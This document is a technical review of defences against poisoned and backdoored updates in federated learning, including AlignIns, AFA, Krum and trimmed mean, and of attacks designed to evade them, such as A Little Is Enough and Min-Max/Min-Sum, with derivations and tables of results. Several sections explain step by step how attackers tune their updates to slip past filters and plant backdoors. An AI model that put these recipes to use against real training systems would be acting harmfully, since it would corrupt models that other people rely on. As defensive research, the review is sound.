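AlignIns, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies the median-based z-score to backdoor attacks. These are harder to detect because the attacker wants the model to keep working on ordinary examples, so a malicious update has to resemble an honest one. An update's size is a poor clue because the attacker can adjust it. Updates also shrink as training converges, which leaves less room for differences in size.

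The direction of an update may still reveal the attacker. The malicious client trains its model both to classify ordinary images correctly and to give a chosen label when the trigger is present. Training on the trigger changes parameters in ways that honest training does not, but these changes need not affect the update's length. For example, if all the entries of an update have the same magnitude, reversing the signs of 5% of them leaves its length unchanged but gives it a cosine similarity of only 0.90 to the original.

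AlignIns computes two scores for each client. The first, which Xu and colleagues call temporal direction alignment, is the cosine similarity between the client's update $\Delta_i$ and the current shared model. AlignIns checks whether this similarity is unusual compared with the other clients', so honest updates don't have to point in the same direction as the model.

Because cosine similarity combines all the parameters into one number, it can hide a change to a few of them. The second score instead uses the sign of each parameter's update. For each parameter, the server determines by majority vote whether the clients' updates are positive or negative. A client's score is the share of the $k$ largest entries in its update, by absolute value, that have the majority's sign. If $k$ is five and four of the signs match, the score is 0.8. In the experiments, $k$ was 30% of the parameters. Using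 only the large entries keeps the many unimportant parameters from obscuring the result.

The server keeps a client only if the median-based z-scores of both are between −1 and 1, the default setting.

Neither score depends on the length of an update. Like FedDAB, AlignIns therefore shortens accepted updates that are longer than their median length. If $S$ is the set of accepted clients and $c$ is the median length of their updates, the combined update is

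$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i \cdot \min\left\{1, \frac{c}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right\}.$$

If the accepted updates have lengths 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6, clipping to the median length shortens the last two to 1.1. Clipping after filtering makes it more likely that honest clients determine this limit.

### How well AlignIns stopped backdoors

In the main experiments, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Four clients were malicious and added a small plus sign to 30% or 50% of their training images. Xu and colleagues used both IID and non-IID data, and drew the non-IID data from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5.

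The detailed comparison covers three attacks. In BadNet, each malicious client trains on images containing the whole trigger. In the distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on images containing only one part of the trigger. In Neurotoxin, attackers change only parameters that the previous round's combined update changed little, so that later honest updates are less likely to overwrite the backdoor.

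The backdoor success rate is how often the model assigns test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The table averages it over the three attacks and both amounts of altered data. A "perfect filter" removes every malicious client and no others. The backdoor success rate with this filter is above zero because even a clean model sometimes misclassifies images as that class.

| Data | Success, plain averaging | Success, AlignIns | Success, perfect filter | Accuracy with no attack, plain averaging | Accuracy with no attack, AlignIns |
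|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 61.7% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 53.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 97.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 63.3% | 59.2% |

AlignIns stopped the backdoors almost as well as the perfect filter. Multi-Krum allowed average backdoor success rates of 50% and 55% on the two non-IID datasets. RLR, a defence that reverses the update of any parameter on which too few clients agree, kept the success rate to 1.9% on non-IID CIFAR-10, but its accuracy with no attack was only 59.9%.

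With no attack, AlignIns was also less accurate than plain averaging, by about four percentage points on non-IID CIFAR-100 and about one point in the other three settings.

Success rates also stayed low in several other tests. When the server chose 20 of 100 clients at random each round, BadNet succeeded on 0.9% of triggered images with IID CIFAR-10 data and 1.9% with non-IID data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the rates were 0.2% for BadNet and 0.4% for Neurotoxin. An attack that searches for an especially effective trigger succeeded 2.0% to 5.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with more than 93% under plain averaging.

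Zhang and colleagues, a separate research group, also tested AlignIns as a comparison for their own method, FedDAB, with 30% to 50% of clients malicious and milder differences between clients' data. Four attacks against AlignIns had average success rates of 4.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.4% on CIFAR-10. Because Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, they had little reason to overstate AlignIns's performance.

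### How much of the credit belongs to the filter

Xu and colleagues also ran AlignIns with some of its parts removed. The figures below are success rates for BadNet on CIFAR-10.

| Parts used | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Sign score only | 2.9% | 94.1% |
| Cosine score only | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Both scores | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| Both scores and clipping | 2.4% | 1.7% |

On IID data, either score alone was enough to stop the backdoor. On non-IID data, the backdoor still succeeded almost half the time when the server used both scores, and it failed only after the server added clipping. This result is therefore good evidence for combining filtering with clipping, but weak evidence for filtering alone. Xu and colleagues don't report a test of clipping without a filter, so it isn't clear how much the filter adds to clipping.

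The cut-offs also mattered. On non-IID CIFAR-10, raising both from 1 to 2 increased BadNet's success rate from 1.7% to 57.5%. For PGD, an attack that keeps the malicious model within a fixed distance of the shared one, the rate rose from 2.3% to 81.3%. On CIFAR-100, the same change had almost no effect.

A stricter cut-off was not always safer. When Xu and colleagues lowered only the cosine cut-off to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, PGD succeeded 63.6% of the time. They write that stricter cut-offs slightly reduce performance because the server may discard honest updates, but this drop was more than slight. Discarding honest clients could have given the remaining attackers more weight, as may have happened with LASA's length score. Lowering both cut-offs to 0.5 kept the success rate at 3.3%, so the effect of the settings is hard to predict.

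### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined update can be from the average of the honest updates, $\bar\Delta_B$. With $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious, the expected squared distance in one round satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta - \bar\Delta_B\rVert^2 \le \left(1 + \frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left(\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+1\right)(2\bar\nu + \bar\zeta) + 8c^2\right).$$

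Here $\bar\nu$ bounds the random error in honest clients' training steps, $\bar\zeta$ bounds how much their training goals differ, and $c$ is the clipping length. The theorem requires $m < n/(3+\epsilon)$, where the positive number $\epsilon$ sets how far below one third the share of attackers must be. It also assumes that honest training steps are correct on average and that the clients' learning rate is small enough.

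The remaining condition is that the filter's cut-offs must be wide enough for the server to keep at least $n - 2m$ clients, which is 12 of the 20 in the main experiments. With no attackers, it would have to keep all of them. The theorem assumes the cut-offs are wide enough, but the default cut-offs of 1 could easily exclude too many clients. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, the server would keep only about nine of 20 clients, as estimated earlier.

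The limit is also loose. With 20 clients and four attackers, the term containing $c$ alone is $10.7c^2$, which allows a distance of more than three times the clipping length. If honest updates are about as long as $c$, a server that ignored every client and left the model unchanged would also be within this limit. The theorem rules out an enormous error, which is valuable against crude attacks, but clipping alone already provides much of that protection. The theorem doesn't limit the success rate of a backdoor, which may need only a small change in the right direction.

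A second theorem bounds the distance between the attacked model and one trained only by honest clients over the whole of training, as long as the server's learning rate falls quickly enough for the sum of its squares to stay finite. The bound grows exponentially with that sum. At a constant rate of 1 for 150 rounds, it would include a factor of at least $2^{150}$, or about $10^{45}$, making it too large to be useful.

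### Attacks outside these tests

Muñoz-González and colleagues write that AFA could still be vulnerable to "more subtle or less aggressive attacks". They leave targeted attacks and backdoors to future work and expect detecting them to require a finer analysis of the updates. None of their three kinds of bad client tried to avoid the filter.

Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns against backdoors, but in their main experiments the attacker doesn't know which defence the server uses. They describe untargeted attacks and attacks designed around AlignIns as outside their primary scope, but briefly test each. Under one untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, AlignIns kept accuracy between 85% and 89%, while plain averaging fell to 21% or less. AlignIns also withstood two simple attempts to imitate the signs of other clients' updates, but *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes a more careful imitation that can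 defeat the sign score.

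## The case that attackers can do harm from inside the accepted range

A filter can only stop harmful updates whose scores differ from those of honest updates. Honest updates vary a good deal because each client trains on different examples, so the accepted range can't be very narrow. Critics of filtering argue that an attacker who knows roughly where the range ends can send updates that stay inside it and still push the model in a harmful direction.

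### Shifting every parameter by a little

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, described the best-known attack of this kind. They object that earlier defences expected an attacker to change at least a few parameters by a lot. Their attack changes every parameter slightly:

1. The malicious clients train on their own data, as honest clients would.
2. For each parameter $j$, the attacker computes the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the malicious clients' results.
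3. Every malicious client sends the same update, in which parameter $j$ has the value $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.

The attacker doesn't need to see any honest client's update. If the data are IID, the malicious clients' own results are a fair sample of everyone's. But the sample is small, so with 12 malicious clients, the estimated mean of a parameter is typically off by about $0.29\sigma$ and the estimated standard deviation by about a fifth. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) noted that the submitted paper didn't say whether the attackers in its experiments had used only their own data.

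A shift of one standard deviation or less can reverse the direction of an update, because the standard deviation measures how much the clients disagree, and this can be far larger than their average change. Suppose honest clients change a parameter by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Shifting the average down by half a standard deviation makes the change −0.015, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

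Baruch and colleagues measured this effect by having every client shift every parameter, with no defence on the server. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a shift of one. On MNIST, the same shifts reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%, respectively. They attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to its harder task, since clients' updates differ more when images are harder to classify.

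### The size of the shift

The attacker wants $z$ to be large, but not so large that a defence discards the malicious values. Baruch and colleagues choose it so that the malicious value becomes the median of all the clients' values for a parameter. With $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious, a majority is $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$ clients. The attacker already controls $m$ of them, so

$$s = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1 - m$$

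honest clients have to lie even further out in the same direction. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the attacker can look up how far out that is. The preprint takes the largest $z$ for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-s}{n},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. In its example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so two honest clients have to lie further out. The fraction is 48/50, or 0.96, which gives a $z$ of 1.75.

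That value is too high, because only the honest clients can lie further out and there are 26 of them, not 50. On average, only about one of 26 honest values lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the attacker needs two. Dividing by the number of honest clients instead gives

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n-m-s}{n-m},$$

which is 24/26 in the example, or 0.923, and a $z$ of about 1.43. The conference version appears to use this second formula, since another of the NeurIPS reviewers restated the paper's condition with $n-m$ in the denominator. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), which reran the attack with the same 50 clients, gives the allowed shift as about 1.5.

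Even the corrected value doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. For any one parameter, the chance that at least two of the 26 honest clients lie beyond 1.43 standard deviations is about 60%, and at 1.75 it is 28%. Baruch and colleagues write that the malicious values will be the median "with high probability", which is too strong for either probability.

The formula allows much smaller shifts when there are fewer attackers. If 12 of 51 clients are malicious, 14 honest clients have to lie further out, and $z$ is 0.60 by the preprint's formula or 0.36 by the corrected one. Yet Baruch and colleagues used shifts of 1 and 1.5 in their main experiments, with at most 12 of 51 clients malicious. Their results show that a defence can let through shifts much larger than the formula allows, though they don't test the formula itself. An attacker can influence a rule that averages several values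 near the median without controlling the median.

Later researchers have often set $z$ by hand. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that computing $z$ from the number of clients was ineffective with a small group of organisations as clients, and uses a value slightly above 1. The attack remains a common test for new defences, for example in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025).

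### Why plain averaging did best in 2019

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, about 20% of 51 clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues compared plain averaging with Krum, a version of the trimmed mean, and Bulyan, which uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values nearest the median. The network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack, so the reported drops in accuracy, which include one of 66%, must be relative to that figure and not in percentage points. The last column converts them into approximate accuracies.

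| Aggregation | Relative drop in accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Every defence did worse than plain averaging, which has no defence. Plain averaging dilutes the attack, since a fifth of the clients shifting by one standard deviation moves the average by only 0.2 standard deviations. On MNIST, 24% of the clients shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by $0.24 \times 1.5 = 0.36$ standard deviations, and plain averaging again did best.

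Krum uses a single client's update, so it can't dilute a malicious update with honest ones. Its accuracy of about 20% is almost the same as when all the clients were malicious (20.9%), as one would expect if Krum picked a malicious update in nearly every round. Even with 5% of clients malicious, its accuracy fell by a third.

The version of the trimmed mean in these tests keeps the $n - 2m$ values nearest the median, which is 31 values with 41 honest and ten malicious clients. If the honest values are normally distributed, the ten malicious values are just close enough to the median to be kept. They then make up about a third of the values instead of a fifth, and the remaining honest values are skewed in the same direction. Together, they shift the mean by about half a standard deviation. In the earlier test, when all clients shifted their values by that much, accuracy was 28.4%, not far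 from the trimmed mean's 33%.

A median and standard-deviation filter could keep malicious clients and exclude honest ones, as LASA's length score probably did against the Min-Max attack.

Plain averaging is still a poor choice despite this experiment, because one client can ruin the average by sending enormous values. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the server's rule could have one malicious client do this while the rest make small shifts. A filter would then remove the first client and leave the others. The experiments are also narrow and old. The NeurIPS reviewer who restated the formula also objected that three models on small datasets, all with one arrangement of clients, weren't enough to establish the attack. The CIFAR-10 network was also weak, reaching 59.6% accuracy with no attack, compared with 89.5% for the network in the AlignIns experiments.

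### Backdoors within the same range

An attacker can also use the allowed range to plant a backdoor. In Baruch and colleagues' version, the attacker starts from the estimated honest mean and trains the model to respond to a trigger, with a penalty that grows quickly once a parameter moves more than $z\sigma_j$ from the mean. The attacker then moves any parameter still outside that range to its edge. Twelve of 51 clients sent the result, with a $z$ of only 0.2. The trigger was a bright five-by-five-pixel square in the corner of an image, and the attacker wanted the model to assign images with this square to class 0.

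| Aggregation | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost perfectly against all three defences and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by four to eight points, but Baruch and colleagues argue that a server's operator wouldn't know what accuracy to expect from a new model.

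Dilution again protected plain averaging, but only against very small shifts. When the attackers raised $z$ to 1 on MNIST and gave the backdoor more weight in training, the backdoor succeeded every time under plain averaging, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 95.6%.

### In range on every parameter, but not on the score

Except for Krum, these defences handle each parameter separately, whereas the filters in this reference accept or reject a whole update based on one or two scores. An update can have ordinary values for every parameter and still have an extreme score, because small deviations add up.

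An idealised calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model has $d$ parameters, that honest values vary independently around their mean, and that they are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest update's squared distance from the mean is then a sum of $d$ independent terms that average $\sigma^2$, so

$$\text{honest distance} \approx \sigma\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{with a standard deviation of about } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

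The typical distance grows with the number of parameters, but its spread doesn't. In a model with a million parameters, about the size of the CIFAR-10 network in *A Little Is Enough*, nearly all honest updates lie between $998\sigma$ and $1{,}002\sigma$ from the mean. A malicious update that shifts every parameter by $z\sigma$ lies at a distance of exactly $z\sigma\sqrt{d}$:

| Shift in every parameter | Distance from the honest mean | Compared with honest updates |
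|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | $500\sigma$ | much closer |
| $1\sigma$ | $1{,}000\sigma$ | the same |
| $1.5\sigma$ | $1{,}500\sigma$ | much further |

A shift of $1.5\sigma$ is not unusual in any single parameter, since about 13% of honest values lie at least that far from the mean. But no honest client is that far out in every parameter, so an update shifted this much in all of them stands out clearly by its distance from the mean, unless there are enough attackers to inflate the standard deviation. A shift near $1\sigma$ in every parameter doesn't stand out. Cosine similarity to the honest mean gives the same threshold if the shift is perpendicular to that mean.

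A smaller shift passes a one-sided filter, which excludes only distant updates. A two-sided filter could exclude it for being too close to the mean, but the attacker can prevent this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-z^2}$ to every parameter. This brings the distance back to about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, and the noise largely cancels out when the server averages the updates from several malicious clients.

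The server also doesn't know the honest mean. If it measures distance from the average of all updates, the attackers pull this reference towards themselves. With a share $p$ of attackers, the dividing line in the same idealised setting moves from $1\sigma$ to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-2p}},$$

which is $1.29\sigma$ with a fifth of the clients malicious and $5\sigma$ with 24 of 50. This bears on a strong claim in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, that no defence without a memory of earlier rounds can stop the attack because the malicious values look normal within any one round. With 24 attackers among 50 clients and the overall average as reference, a shift of $1.5\sigma$ is indeed closer than the honest updates. A server with a trustworthy reference could still detect it by distance, so the claim is too general.

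An update can also have a normal score when one of its parameters is far from normal. An attacker who leaves every other parameter at the honest mean can move one by $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, a thousand standard deviations in the example, and the update will be only as far from the mean as a typical honest one. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) describes this margin of $\sqrt{d}$ as a general weakness of distance-based defences. Bulyan's second stage was designed for this case.

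In real updates, parameters are correlated and some clients' updates are longer than others', so the distances of honest updates vary far more than the calculation suggests, which gives the attacker more room. For instance, under the same assumptions, Krum with 12 attackers among 51 clients should select honest updates once the shift exceeds about $1.36\sigma$, but Baruch and colleagues found that it selected the malicious update at $1.5\sigma$ in the MNIST experiment.

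### The largest shift within a distance limit

Instead of fixing a shift per parameter, an attacker can work with the distance directly. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, start from the average $\bar\Delta$ of the honest updates that the attacker knows and add a harmful direction $p$:

$$\Delta_m = \bar\Delta + \gamma p .$$

The attacker then looks for the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the malicious update among the honest ones. In the Min-Max attack, the limit is the largest distance between two honest updates:

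$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert .$$

In the Min-Sum attack, the limit applies to the sum of the squared distances. It may be no larger than the same sum for the honest update with the largest one:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta_m - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 .$$

To find $\gamma$, the attacker starts with a large value, reduces it until the inequality holds, and then moves it up and down in ever smaller steps. All the malicious clients send the same update. The attacker doesn't need to know the server's rule. If they can't see the honest updates, they compute substitutes from the malicious clients' own data.

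The Min-Sum limit, the second inequality, allows the malicious update to be as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update, but no further. This is because the sum of squared distances from any point to $n$ updates equals $n$ times the squared distance from that point to their average, plus a constant. If a server scores clients by their distance from the honest average, any cut-off that excludes the attacker also excludes an honest client or falls exactly at that client's distance.

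In the idealised setting above, both limits come to about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, the equivalent of shifting every parameter by $1\sigma$. Unusual honest clients raise them. If ten honest updates differ from one another in unrelated directions and any two are 10 units apart, an attacker who moves in yet another direction can go 7.4 units from the average under Min-Max and 6.7 under Min-Sum. If two of the ten clients instead have unusual data, so that their updates are 20 units from each of the other eight and 26.5 from each other, the limits rise to 20.2 and 17.1 units. The attacker can then move more than 2.5 times as far from the average without breaking either rule.

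The damage also depends on the direction in which the attacker shifts the update. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions: the reverse of the average update, the reverse of its signs, and a shift of each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation. None did the most damage in every test. In an attack tailored to Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation direction reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for the reversed average. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes, the reversed average did the most damage.

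### Min-Max and Min-Sum against AFA

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested these attacks on AFA, the filter by Muñoz-González and colleagues, with a fifth of the clients malicious. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy AFA lost when the attacker knew neither the server's rule nor the honest updates. AlexNet and VGG11 are image networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
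|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Purchase | 91.7% | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 66.8% | 5.5 | 22.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 73.2% | 10.3 | 19.9 | 10.2 |
| FEMNIST | 84.6% | 4.6 | 74.0 | 46.0 |

The Min-Max attack on AFA is the most direct evidence that an attacker can get past a median and standard-deviation filter without sending unusual-looking updates. AFA had kept CIFAR-10 error within two percentage points of normal when three of ten clients sent random noise or relabelled their data. Against Min-Max, it lost about 20 points of accuracy. An attacker who knew the server used AFA did even more harm in most cases.

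The results depend heavily on the data. On MNIST and Purchase, where honest clients send similar updates, none of the three attacks reduced AFA's accuracy by as much as two points. The large losses came on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting and honest updates vary widely. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made the clients in MNIST and Purchase increasingly different, all the attacks became more harmful against Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median. But scattered updates don't help an attacker against every rule. On FEMNIST, Min-Max reduced Krum's accuracy by only 1.1 points, because Krum selects an update with close neighbours and the malicious updates were far from the honest ones.

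The shift used for A Little Is Enough in this comparison was probably small, which may explain why the attack looks weak. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr computed $z$ from the numbers of clients and attackers. With ten attackers among 50 clients, the two formulas give only 0.47 or 0.25, whereas Baruch and colleagues had used 1 on CIFAR-10.

The table has no column for plain averaging, so we can't tell from it whether AFA reduced the harm or increased it. All 50 CIFAR-10 clients also took part in every round. When the server instead chose ten at random each round, Min-Max lowered AFA's accuracy by only 3.6 points with AlexNet and 1.7 with VGG11. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that many rounds then contain few malicious clients, so the number of clients an attacker can realistically control matters a great deal.

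### The objection from longer local training

In these experiments, each client sent a gradient from a single training step. In practice, clients usually train for longer before sending an update. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) let clients go through their data five times per round and found that Min-Max did little damage, even under plain averaging, on Purchase and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

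Their explanation starts from the usual choice of direction, the reverse of the average update $\bar\Delta$. The malicious update is then a multiple of that average,

$$\Delta_m = -\lambda \bar\Delta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert \bar\Delta \rVert} - 1,$$

so Min-Max amounts to sending a reversed and rescaled copy of the honest result. On Purchase, Zheng and colleagues found that the distance limit kept $\lambda$ between −1 and 2, and that $\lambda$ had to exceed 2 to do much harm.

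If a fifth of the clients are malicious and each sends $-\lambda\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the honest average, the combined update is $(0.8 - 0.2\lambda)\bar\Delta$. At $\lambda = -1$, the attackers send the honest average and change nothing. At $\lambda = 2$, the model still moves in the right direction, at 40% of its normal speed, and it stops only at $\lambda = 4$. Longer training probably lowers $\lambda$ because the changes that clients agree on accumulate over many steps, while some of their random disagreement cancels out. This makes the average update long compared with the distances between clients, which set the limit on $\gamma$.

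This is a serious objection to treating the 2021 figures as typical, but the evidence for it comes from two fairly easy datasets and one harmful direction. That direction was the most effective one on Purchase in the earlier tests, so the Purchase result is a fair test of the attack. Other directions had done much more damage on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Min-Max also considerably harmed plain averaging in the LASA experiments on FEMNIST.

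Zheng and colleagues do not conclude that defences are safe either. When they raised $\lambda$ to a more suitable value, accuracy fell substantially even with robust aggregation. *PoisonedFL* (2024) raises a different doubt. It claims that such attacks lose force because the attackers coordinate within a round but not across rounds.

### Tests on water and oilfield systems in 2026

Two studies from 2026 test attacks that avoid detection in federations where clients train for more than one step per round. In both, industrial sites jointly train a model that detects cyberattacks on their equipment. Neither study's server filters updates by median and standard deviation, so the results show what attackers can do within other kinds of limits.

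*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained a cyberattack detector on recordings from a small water treatment plant built for security research. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained for 25 rounds, going through their data twice in each. The paper measured harm by targeted recall, the share of readings from a chosen set of cyberattacks that the detector flags. When the server combined updates with Krum, the Min-Max attack lowered targeted recall by 14.7 percentage points.

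That figure overstates the attack. Because Krum relies on one client's data, it lost 9.2 points even in other tests where it accepted no malicious update. At most about 5.5 points are therefore due to Min-Max, in an experiment with three repetitions. Nijsse and colleagues single out two cruder attacks on plain averaging, which lost 7.1 points when attackers reversed an update's signs and 8.8 when they scaled it up. This part of the study fits the objection of Zheng and colleagues better than the 2021 results.

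The same study has stronger evidence for a simpler way to stay in range. In four other attacks, the malicious clients trained normally on falsified readings and sent the resulting updates. Targeted recall still fell by 4.2 to 6.2 points with the coordinate-wise median, and by 6.0 to 8.6 with plain averaging. The detector's overall performance didn't fall, so a server that checked only that would have missed the damage. Nijsse and colleagues argue that differences in equipment and daily cycles scatter honest updates enough for such an attacker to hide among them. Krum rejected all of the malicious updates, however, so they could be told apart from honest ones.

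In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who aims for the edge of the accepted region. They divided public network traffic among ten simulated oilfield sites, using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5 to make the data non-IID. The server computes a reference update from a small clean dataset. It accepts a site's update if that update is at most 3.5 times as long as the reference and the cosine similarity between the two is at least −0.3. The cosine limit is loose so that honest sites with unusual traffic can pass.

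The attacker knows both limits. Each malicious site sends an update at 95% of the maximum length and with a cosine similarity of −0.28, pointing as far as possible in the direction that increases the model's error. The server rejected none of these updates. The table gives the detector's macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives every type of traffic equal weight.

| Server's rule | No attack | 2 of 10 sites malicious | 3 of 10 sites malicious |
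|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.393 | 0.046 |
| Length limit only | 0.706 | 0.398 | 0.039 |
| Length and cosine limits | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0.571 |
| Both limits, then clipping | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.641 |

The attackers did real harm from inside the accepted region, but far less than they did with no cosine limit. A rough calculation shows why. A typical honest update was 1.22 times as long as the reference, but an attacker could send one 3.3 times as long. With only the length limit, three attackers pushing straight backwards have a combined length of 10, against at most 8.5 for the seven honest sites, so the model moves the wrong way. The cosine limit forces most of each malicious update sideways, leaving only 28% of its length pointing backwards, or a total of 2.8 for the three attackers. Aljumaily and colleagues attribute the protection to limiting the attackers' influence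 rather than detecting them.

With three attackers, clipping every accepted update to the reference's length recovered about half of the remaining loss. Multi-Krum did better, at 0.693, but the attack was designed around the limits on length and cosine similarity, so the comparison favours Multi-Krum.

The clean reference was essential. When the server used the previous round's combined update instead, the attackers gradually shifted that reference until the server rejected 85% of honest updates with two malicious sites and 97% with three. Macro-F1 fell below 0.02 in both cases. Filters such as AFA also lack a clean reference because they compare clients with an average that includes the attackers, although they recompute that average every round.

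Backdoors passed the filter completely. Malicious sites trained on attack traffic that carried a trigger and was labeled "normal", and the finished detector classified essentially all such traffic as normal. These updates were short and well aligned with the reference, so neither limit applied and clipping made almost no difference. When the attackers tripled the length of their updates, clipping cut the success rate from 87% to 5%.

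A stricter limit constrains attackers more, but it also makes the server reject more honest updates. Raising the minimum cosine similarity from −0.3 to 0 improved macro-F1 with three attackers from 0.571 to 0.640. With no attackers, it raised the share of honest updates rejected from 0.9% to 16.5% overall, and to about a third in the last third of training.

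## The case that the filter excludes honest clients with unusual data

An honest client's score can be far from the median because its data are rare. Even researchers who build robust methods acknowledge this problem. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) warns in its impact statement that filtering out outliers may discard minority perspectives. *FLARE* (2025) makes the same criticism of robust aggregation on strongly non-IID data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Touat and colleagues showed that classical robust methods can remove honest clients with statistically rare data, which particularly affects minority groups.

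Each client's update moves the model towards parameters that fit its own data. If all clients hold random samples from the same pool, their updates differ only by chance, and larger samples shrink the differences. If their data come from different populations, the differences remain however much data each client uses.

### A hospital with rare patients

Suppose ten hospitals train a model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0 and should end at 1. Parameter $a$ captures a pattern common to all patients, and $b$ captures one found only in a rare disease that a single hospital treats. In every round, each hospital moves $a$ halfway to 1, and the hospital that treats the rare disease also moves $b$ halfway to 1. The other nine leave $b$ unchanged because their data contain no information about it.

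The server scores each update by its cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median of all ten.

| Round | Model at the start | Update from the nine | Update from the tenth | Tenth hospital's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.45 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0) | (0.125, 0) | (0.125, 0.5) | 0.24 |
| 4 | (0.875, 0) | (0.063, 0) | (0.063, 0.5) | 0.12 |

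The nine ordinary hospitals always have a similarity of 1, which puts the tenth 3.2 standard deviations below the median. A filter with a multiplier of 2 therefore excludes it every round. As the model learns $a$, that part of everyone's update shrinks, but the tenth hospital's correction to $b$ stays the same size because the server never applies it, so the hospital's updates look more unusual over time. With plain averaging, the server would apply a tenth of the correction each round, and $b$ would reach 0.92 after 50 rounds instead of staying at 0.

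AFA could make the exclusion permanent, since it blocks clients whose updates it has rejected often enough. But real hospitals never agree as closely as these nine. Late in training, their updates are mostly random variation, which widens the accepted range and could lead the filter to accept the tenth hospital's updates again.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy for the minority

Excluding honest clients can lower the model's overall accuracy even when nobody attacks. It can also make the model fail for groups that appear only in the excluded clients' data, and overall accuracy may barely reflect this. If patients with a rare disease make up 1% of the test set, misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

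With no attack, AlignIns lost about four points of overall accuracy on non-IID CIFAR-100 and less than one on IID data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) found much larger drops in accuracy for other robust rules in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They trained on MNIST with no malicious clients and made each digit about half as common as the one before it. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal block. The paper's appendix lists 24 clients, though the main text says 20. With 24, about twelve clients would hold only the most common digit, six only the second most common and three only the third. The last three would share the other seven digits.

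| Aggregation | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
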